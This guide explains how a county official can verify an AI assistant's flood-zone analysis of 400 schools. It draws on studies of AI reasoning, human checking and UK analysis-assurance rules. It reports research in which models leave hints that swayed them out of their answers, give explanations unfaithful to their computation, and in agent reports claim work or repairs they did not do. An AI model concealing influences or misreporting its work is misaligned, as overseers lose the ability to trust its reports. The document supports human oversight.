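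In 2025, Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this to twelve models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers in all. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced, depending on the model. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Three methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same answers.

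A second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), looked separately at the reasoning text and the final answer a user sees. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgement in the first study. In the second, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases, so users who saw only the answer would rarely have learned of the hint. Young detected mentions in the second study by searching for words such as "source" and "pattern". Long reasoning texts can contain these words by chance, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the reasoning is worth opening if the assistant lets the official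 see it.

The county's request can accidentally contain a hint. Suppose the official writes, "Last year we had 47 schools at risk. How many are there now?" If the assistant tries zone AE alone and gets 47, it may settle on that zone because the count matches, then give a plausible reason for the choice without mentioning last year's figure. The official can test for this by asking again in a new chat without the 47, though one different answer proves little because answers also vary by chance.

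In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, and add the tens. According to Barez and colleagues, it had actually worked partly from stored patterns such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". The description was wrong even though the sum was right, which can happen because a model can learn to add and to describe addition separately.

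An explanation can even hide a mistake. In another incident from Kuznetsov and colleagues, a program that looked up local wildlife passed latitude and longitude in the wrong order for more than two years, so its species lists came from the wrong part of the planet. The list for an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, and the model wrote that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". People looked at such answers several times without noticing the error, perhaps because the explanation made an absurd result sound reasonable.

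### What an explanation is still good for

Explanations can still be useful despite these results. Barez and colleagues mention a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. An explanation that leaves out a hint may still describe the other steps accurately. The tests also use short questions that a model can often answer without writing any steps, unlike a request to measure 400 distances.

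METR argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and Young thinks his results support this. In 88% of his cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint. Someone checking the reasoning for signs of outside influence would have found them in most cases, even if it left out much else.

The official can also check an explanation as an argument, without knowing whether it describes what the model really did. Suppose the assistant writes:

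1. One degree is about 111 kilometres.
2. So 0.0009 degrees is about 100 metres.
3. So a buffer of 0.0009 degrees reaches 100 metres in every direction.

A colleague who knows maps can see that the third step is wrong, because at 40.7° north the buffer would reach only about 76 metres east and west. That is useful to know wherever the text came from, and the colleague can now search the script for 0.0009.

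If the argument is sound, the official knows only that the described method would work. The explanation at the start of this section describes a good method that the script didn't follow. So the official has to check the record separately from the argument.

The script is a better explanation of the calculation than any text. Young describes an earlier method called Faithful CoT, in which a model turns a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer, so the program is guaranteed to show how the answer came about. The same is true of the county's script, provided that the table came from running it, which a clean rerun can test. The script doesn't show why the assistant chose zone AE, but the official only needs to see the choice and decide whether it is right.

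### Asking the assistant to check itself

Recent results suggest that a general request for a check, such as "Are you sure? Please double-check," isn't enough, even though models have improved since 2024. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite research from that year that found language models unreliable at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks each. Every run ended with the agent reviewing its own report. The researchers still found the same kinds of failure in all eight combinations, including those with the strongest models. They conclude that the agents lacked the ability to check their reports against their findings and revise them when the two didn't match.

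It helps to tell a checking model what to compare. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports along with the records of the work and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 60% of the false claims, and about one in five of its flags was wrong. They then used the same model to build a checker that went through each report claim by claim, comparing observations, sources, completeness and technical explanations with the record. This version found 87% of the false claims, and only about one in eleven of its flags was wrong. The comparison doesn't show which part of the new procedure made the difference.

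The reviewer also needs the files. Fei and colleagues compared two AI reviewers with human experts on 50 runs. One reviewer saw only the transcript of each run and found 64% of the failures the experts had found. The other could also open the code, logs and data, and found 81%. It also followed more detailed instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI reviewer detected planted problems with 55% accuracy from the paper alone, and with 82% accuracy when it also had the logs and code.

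Even a reviewer with evidence can accept numbers it should reject. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each number, its surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's files. The model recognised more of the properly supported numbers than their simple program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misplaced ones.

Leading questions are another problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints in questions to eleven models. Their explanations mentioned the hints in only 20.7% of all trials, counting those in which the hint hadn't changed the answer. When he then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had noticed the hints and left them out, but his follow-up question was leading, and he doesn't report asking it after questions without hints. "Did you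 reproject the layers?" is leading in the same way. A better question is "Which line of the script converts the flood layer, and what was its extent before and after?"

The official should also avoid suggesting an answer. One of Mehta's hints attributed a wrong answer to a user described as usually correct, and models chose that answer 45.5% of the time. If the official writes "I expected about 47", a second answer of 47 is very weak evidence that the figure is right.

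Specific feedback from outside the model is more promising. In the GeoContra experiments, models repaired scripts after being told which rules they had broken. The official can do something similar with facts from the earlier checks, such as by asking the assistant to explain why the county's area comes out at 2,610 square kilometres when the official figure is 1,500. The corrected script needs the same check again, because the assistant may report a repair that it hasn't made.

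### Requests that produce something to check

A weak request for the county's analysis might be:

> Which of our schools are in or near the flood zone? Explain your reasoning step by step and double-check your answer.

It leaves the distance and the flood zone open, and it asks for more text. The assistant can satisfy it with a list of names and a convincing paragraph, without running anything. A stronger request would be:

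> Use the attached school register and flood map. For each of the 400 schools, calculate the distance to the flood zone and say whether the school is inside the zone or within 100 metres of it. The flood zone means all polygons coded A or AE. List any other codes in the file. Do the analysis in one script that starts from the original files. Measure in metres on a local grid and name the grid. After each step, have the script read and print each layer's CRS, row count and extent. Give me the script, its full log and a table of all 400 schools. For every number in your summary, name the file, column and run it came from, and mark any number that didn't come from these files. List every choice I left open, the value you used, and anything you didn't do or couldn't check. If the files can't answer the question, say so and don't estimate.

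The first paragraph settles questions that the assistant might otherwise answer badly on its own. The second produces a log in which the official can see a missing conversion. The third links the summary to the files, and the fourth shows which decisions the official still has to make.

The log of a correct run might begin like this:

| After this step | CRS | Rows | Extent, west to east |
|---|---|---|---|
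| Read the schools | Longitude and latitude | 400 | −74.2 to −73.8 |
| Read the flood polygons | Web Mercator | 1,260 | −8,260,000 to −8,215,000 |
| Select zones A and AE | Web Mercator | 840 | −8,260,000 to −8,215,000 |
| Convert the schools | UTM zone 18 | 400 | 568,000 to 601,000 |
| Convert the flood zone | UTM zone 18 | 840 | 567,000 to 602,000 |

The official can check the conversion without understanding the coordinates, by seeing that both layers end up in the same system, their extents are now similar, and no schools have disappeared. If the two "Convert" lines are missing, or the numbers in the last column don't change at those lines, the script hasn't done what the county asked for.

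The sources of the numbers fit into a second table:

| Statement in the summary | Source that the assistant gives | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| 62 schools are at risk | Result table, "within 100 m" column, 100-metre run | Filters the column and counts |
| 43 of them are inside the zone | Result table, rows with a distance of 0 | Filters the column and counts |
| The zone covers 163 square kilometres | Log, after conversion to UTM | Finds the line and checks the CRS |
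| The last major flood was in 2011 | Not from these files | Looks it up or deletes it |

If the summary contains many numbers, the official can first check those that affect the decision. They can check the year of the last flood later, or remove it from the summary.

The lists of choices and gaps are the least reliable part of the reply because the model writes them. They may leave something out or include things that never happened. When Mehta told models to report any hints they saw, they always reported the planted ones, but in a control experiment they also reported hints in 68% of cases where there were none. He detected reports in the main experiment by searching for words such as "hint". If he did the same in the control, a reply like "I see no hints" might have counted, so the real rate could be lower. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models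 follow the misleading hints more often. Asking for a script that prints its row counts is unlikely to have that effect, but a long list of requests for the model to examine itself might.

So the official should compare the list of choices with the script. For the county, this mostly means finding the buffer distance, zone codes, spatial predicate and CRS in the code. If the list gives 100 metres but the script contains 0.0009, the answer is based on 0.0009. An official who can't read code can ask a colleague to find these four values, which should take a few minutes.

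Some assistants can't provide a script or a log, or will only describe one. The official can still check the table with known values, rules and spot checks. If the assistant offers only an explanation for a number, the official should treat it like a figure from memory, and somebody has to look it up or measure it before the county uses it.

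## How much to check before acting, and who can do it

Running every check on the county's list would take days, and some uses of the list don't justify even an hour of checking. Suppose the county will hire a flood engineer if more than 30 schools are at risk. The correct count might be 62, but the assistant might report 58 if it measured in Web Mercator or 47 if it left out zone A. All three counts are above 30, so the county would hire the engineer with either error. Leaving out zone A does matter when the county uses the list to decide which schools get flood defences, because a school wrongly left off would stay unprotected.

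So the first thing to work out is which answer would change the decision, and how far the assistant's answer is from it.

### One school near the limit

Suppose the assistant measures 95 metres from a school to the flood zone. The school's position has a standard error, or typical error, of 9 metres, and the flood line has one of 12 metres. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a standard error of √(9² + 12²) = 15 metres. The measurement is 5 metres short of the 100-metre limit, which is a third of the combined standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 37% chance that the school lies beyond the limit.

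The same calculation works for any school:

| Distance to the limit, in standard errors | Chance that the school is on the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 37% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

A school measured at 40 metres is four standard errors from the limit, so the chance that its true distance falls on the other side is about 1 in 30,000. Measuring it more precisely would waste time.

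The standard error covers only ordinary inaccuracy, though. If the assistant measured in Web Mercator, its 95 metres are 72 metres on the ground, and if it used an old flood map, the distance could be wrong by any amount. The official should rule out such mistakes before relying on these percentages.

### What a survey is worth

Suppose defences for one school cost $50,000, and an unprotected school in the zone would lose $400,000. (The zone here includes the 100 metres around it.) For the school at 95 metres, the chance that it is in the zone is 63%. The county can act now or find out the truth first:

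| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the school unprotected | 0.63 × $400,000 = $252,000 |
| Protect it without a survey | $50,000 |
| Find out for certain, then protect it only if it is in the zone | 0.63 × $50,000 = $31,500, plus the survey |

Without a survey, the county should protect the school. Perfect information would save it another $18,500 on average, so no survey of this school can be worth more than that.

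The result depends on several assumptions:

- The $400,000 is the average loss over the lifetime of the defences, not the damage from one flood.
- The defences prevent all of that loss.
- A school at 99 metres loses the full amount and a school at 101 metres loses nothing. Real floods don't stop at a line.
- The county knows nothing else about the school's distance, and it cares only about average costs.
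- There is enough money for every school that needs defences. If there isn't, $50,000 spent on the wrong school leaves another one unprotected.

Under these assumptions, protecting a school pays off whenever the chance that it is in the zone exceeds 50,000 ÷ 400,000, or 12.5%. A survey is worth most where the county could easily make the wrong choice, and that is not at 100 metres:

| Measured distance | Chance of being in the zone | Best choice without a survey | Most that a survey can be worth |
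|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres | 98% | Protect | $1,100 |
| 95 metres | 63% | Protect | $18,500 |
| 117 metres | 13% | Protect, but only just | $43,600 |
| 130 metres | 2.3% | Don't protect | $8,000 |
| 150 metres | 0.04% | Don't protect | $150 |

If a perfect survey costs $5,000, it is worth buying for schools measured at between 81 and 133 metres. The range reaches further beyond the limit than inside it because leaving out a school that needs defences costs more than protecting one that doesn't. (If the funding rules demand a distance of 100 metres or less, the county can't use the 12.5% threshold, and a survey settles whether the school is eligible.)

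A real survey also has to reduce the uncertainty that affects the decision. Suppose a surveyor fixes the school's position at exactly 95 metres, but the flood line remains uncertain by 12 metres. The county would still decide to protect the school in about 98% of cases, so this survey would be worth only about $300, and better flood data would be more useful.

Quick checks on the whole analysis can be worth far more than a survey of one school. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant measured in Web Mercator and so left four schools off the list. Each school would lose $400,000 because it lacked defences that cost $50,000, a net loss of $350,000. The expected cost of the mistake is 0.1 × 4 × $350,000, or $140,000. Comparing the county's area with the official figure would catch the mistake in ten minutes.

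### What people do with an AI's analysis

These calculations assume that somebody does the checks and notices what is wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a valid answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. A quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Checking when something looks suspicious doesn't help against silent errors, because they look normal.

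When researchers watch people work, they see less checking than people reported in the survey. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people without training in data analysis or charts used ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars. In 60 sessions, the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data or the method. The group was small and had no personal stake in the results, so the difference from the survey doesn't prove that people exaggerate how much they check.

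Of the 178 charts, 42 were unusable or hard to use, and ChatGPT didn't identify any of them as a problem. It didn't mention the fault in 12 cases and offered an optional improvement in the other 30. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenues, but one showed the trend rising where the other showed it falling, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average. Lee and colleagues report that people often trusted a chart because it looked clear or because ChatGPT had followed their instructions.

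Telling people to look for errors doesn't solve the problem. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals judged eight analyses of a television company's sales. They saw a plain description of each method and its results, but not the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the top three participants earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, to make sure they read carefully.

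Participants didn't find any of the flaws consistently, and each participant missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Spotting many of these required no technical knowledge. For example, most participants didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays.

They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. An official who reads "I selected the flood zone" may likewise not think of zone A, because nothing in the sentence is wrong. Omissions are easier to spot with a list of what should be there, so the official can write down the expected zones before reading the assistant's answer.

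People who analyse data for a living have more ways to check. In what they describe as the first study of how analysts do this, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 analysts at a software company judge analyses by an earlier version of ChatGPT (*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*). The analysts could see the code, an explanation, and the data before, during and after the calculation. The researchers recorded 52 attempts to check the analyses, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error.

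In 41 of the 52 cases, the analysts began by asking what procedure the AI had followed. After noticing a possible problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the numbers made sense. Simple checks worked well. One analyst doubted a count of 2,800 flights for a single day, and another noticed that a list of Bollywood films included "Jurassic World". Analysts who didn't know Python could often follow the steps because they knew how to filter and join tables in other software.

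One task was to find how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI added up the units instead of counting the different products. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to look through the original data and work out what the answer should be. Because the explanation had shaped that expectation, the wrong number matched it, and the analyst approved it. An official can avoid this by estimating the number of schools in one township from the flood map before opening the assistant's table.

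Specialists can be misled too, even with their own data. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) followed ten researchers who study how cells are arranged in tissue. The researchers used Claude Science, Anthropic's software for scientific analysis. Checking whether a computed outline follows a cell in an image is similar to checking whether a mapped flood zone follows the official line.

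All ten participants looked at the images and said that an explanation and code would not be enough to make them trust a result they couldn't see. But the agent produced only static pictures, which people can't zoom into or compare layer by layer. Four participants opened their data in a separate image viewer, and one of them got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight of the ten had trouble following what the agent was doing.

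Some cells in one result were unusually large because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding the cells' edges, but the researcher put their size down to the tissue. Someone who knows the county well could similarly explain away an odd result, for example by saying a township has few schools at risk because it lies on higher ground. It helps to check such an explanation against the elevation data. Hugie and colleagues didn't assess whether the finished analyses were correct, so their study doesn't show how many errors the specialists missed.

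None of these studies involved a flood map, and most of the AI systems in them are older than the best ones of late 2026. Together, the studies suggest dividing up the checking. The official can judge whether the list answers the county's question, a colleague who knows GIS can follow the steps, and someone who knows flood maps can approve the choice of zones.

### Making a result easy to check

Explanations don't always make people more careful. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

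Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, which could explain such results. They tested this by changing both. When the task was hard to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were offered a bonus for correct work.

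So an explanation helps if it makes checking cheaper than it would otherwise be. A paragraph about projections and buffers doesn't do that for most officials, because they would still have to open the files and measure. A small picture of each school near the limit would. It could show:

- the outline of the school's main building
- the official flood map, with every zone code labelled
- a line from the building to the nearest edge of the zone
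- a scale bar in metres on the ground
- the edition of the flood map and the school's identifier.

If finding and measuring a school in GIS software takes ten minutes, 20 schools take more than three hours. With the pictures, a first look at each school might take one minute, and the colleague would measure only the doubtful ones. The pictures must come from the original flood map, because if the assistant draws them from its own filtered layer, zone A will be missing from them too.

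The checker should see the assistant's answer last, as in any blind check. Even then, a wrong answer can persuade a checker who has made the same mistake. Hugie and colleagues describe a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. For a close case, a second checker should therefore measure the school independently.

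The assistant's choices also need to be easy to see. Virk and Liu repeated their test with 18 new participants, this time presenting each method as separate steps. One task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps alone noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. When each step also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help on other tasks, and the groups were too small to show which format is better.

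For the county, the list of used and unused zone codes could be one such step.

Readers of a public map also need specific guidance on checking it. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people liked reminders to check results but disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to check. On the county's map, a note with the name of the official flood map to open and where to report a misplaced school would be more useful than "This map may contain errors".

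### What the British government requires

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is the British government's rulebook for all analysis that its officials use, including geographical analysis. It answers several questions that an American county also faces, though it doesn't bind the county.

It uses "assurance" to mean making sure that an analysis is fit for its purpose. This includes verification, which tests whether the analysis meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether it meets its users' needs. If the specification is to select zone AE, a script that does so correctly passes verification, but it fails validation if the county also needs to protect schools near zone A.

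Two rules apply to every analysis, however small. Somebody must assure it, and that person must be independent of the analyst. The book names four roles:

| Role | Task | Who this could be in the county |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Says what the analysis is for and accepts it as fit for purpose | The official responsible for flood defences |
| Analyst | Designs and carries out the analysis, and tests it | The person who instructs the assistant |
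| Assurer | Reviews those tests and adds others | A GIS colleague who took no part in the analysis |
| Approver | Confirms that the assurance was adequate | The head of the department |

For quick or simple work, one person can have several roles but can't be both analyst and assurer. Each role has one accountable person, so the county can't pass responsibility to the assistant. These rules also mean that the official who wrote the request shouldn't be the only person to check the answer, even after asking a second AI to review it.

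How much checking an analysis needs depends on the risk, which combines how likely an error is with how much damage it would do. The analyst usually can't change how much damage an error would do, so the checks aim to make errors less likely. If the risk is high, the analyst has to consider new checks. If these can't reduce the risk, the organisation should consider dropping the analysis or transferring the risk, and a commissioner who still accepts the risk should fully understand it. A medium risk needs the commissioner's agreement, while a low risk can be acceptable with the existing checks.

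The book usually treats AI models as black boxes, meaning that people can't easily see how they turn inputs into outputs. These models need the same risk assessment as other methods, but the design of the analysis and expert review of its outputs matter more. The county's case is partly easier because a colleague can read and test the script.

The Government Analysis Function also requires documentation, even if the analyst is the only user. Separate logs record the data, the assumptions, and each decision, including who made it and why. An assurance statement lists the checks and the known limitations. Data can have a "sunset date", after which somebody must review or replace it. For the county, that could be the date of the next flood map.

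A small county may have nobody suitable to act as assurer. The book suggests a network of analysts who review each other's work, a partnership with another department, or an outside reviewer. Two neighbouring counties could exchange reviews. To train assurers, one British department has people examine a sabotaged model. The county could do the same with a copy of its table with zone A removed.

Rules of this kind don't prevent every mistake. The Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its checks failed to catch. It investigated why, and commissioned and published an independent review.

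### A plan for three uses

The plan below applies these ideas to three uses of the school analysis. The sketch helps the county decide whether the problem deserves a proper study, the public map shows residents which schools are at risk, and the funding decision determines which schools get defences. Each column also includes the checks in the columns to its left.

| | Internal sketch | Public map | Funding decision |
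|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Number of schools, county area, zone codes, a look at the official flood map | The spreadsheet rules, the eight map steps, every school measured at between 50 and 150 metres | Clean rerun of the script, recount without a buffer, the other targeted schools, 60 random schools, surveys where they are worth the cost |
| Who checks | The official, then a colleague for a few minutes | A GIS colleague, and someone who knows flood maps | A GIS colleague who hasn't worked on the analysis, a flood specialist, and a surveyor if necessary |
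| Who approves | The official | The head of the department | A named senior person, who sees the results of the checks |
| Record | The request, the script, the data sources and the date | The edition of each layer, each check with its result, and the checker's name | All choices with reasons, the full sample, unresolved schools, and a signed statement of the remaining limitations |
| Rough effort | Half an hour | One or two days | One or two weeks |

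The effort estimate assumes a county with 400 schools and a colleague who knows GIS. For the funding decision, the spot checks alone cover 105 schools and take 17.5 hours, at ten minutes per school. Two weeks of work is easy to justify, because defences for 62 schools would cost $3.1 million and leaving out one school that needs them would cost $350,000 on average.

The sketch can contain errors that don't affect its purpose. The official should stop using it if schools are missing from the table, if the county's area is off by more than 4%, or if the assistant left out a zone that belongs in the analysis. The official should also stop if the count is close to the number that would change the decision. For example, if the county will commission a study when more than 30 schools are at risk and the assistant finds 33, the sketch isn't good enough.

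A public map needs stricter limits because a correction may not reach everyone who saw the first version, as happened with the map of suspected arsons in Georgia. The county shouldn't publish a map that misplaces a place name, puts a school on the wrong side of the 100-metre line, or shows an area without data in the same colour as a safe one. Schools whose measured distance is too close to the line to classify can have their own symbol.

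For the funding decision, any of these results should stop the approval:

1. The script doesn't reproduce the delivered table from the original files.
2. The recount lists a different set of schools, and nobody can explain every difference.
3. The random sample contains an error. The county then needs a corrected analysis and a new sample.
4. The flood specialist rejects a zone code or finds a newer map.
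5. A school is still unresolved, and the choice between protecting it and leaving it out would depend on the answer.

The fifth result doesn't have to delay the other schools. The county can approve the clear cases and hold back money for the unresolved ones until the surveys are finished.

The recount covers all 400 schools, so it tests the calculation better than the random sample does. The sample is mainly for finding mistakes in the data, so the people checking it need sources that the assistant didn't use.

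An analysis can easily move from one column to another without anyone deciding to move it. For example, somebody puts the internal sketch into a presentation, and a year later the council uses it to allocate money. The file and the map should both state their permitted use, such as "For internal planning only, based on the 2026 flood map". Anyone who wants to use the analysis for something more important then has to complete the checks in the next column.

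For a repeated analysis, such as next year's rerun of the approved script, the Government Analysis Function advises concentrating on the version, the data and the settings. A colleague would confirm that the script hasn't changed, that the new flood file uses the same zone codes, and that every school added to or dropped from the list can be explained.

Sometimes the council votes the next day and there is only one afternoon for checking. The book advises dealing with the greatest risks first and telling the commissioner what remains. The colleague could confirm the county's area and the zone codes in the first half hour, then measure as many schools near the limit as possible, starting with those just beyond it that the list would leave unprotected. The statement to the council should say that nobody has checked a random sample or recounted the schools, so the council can decide whether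 to vote or wait.
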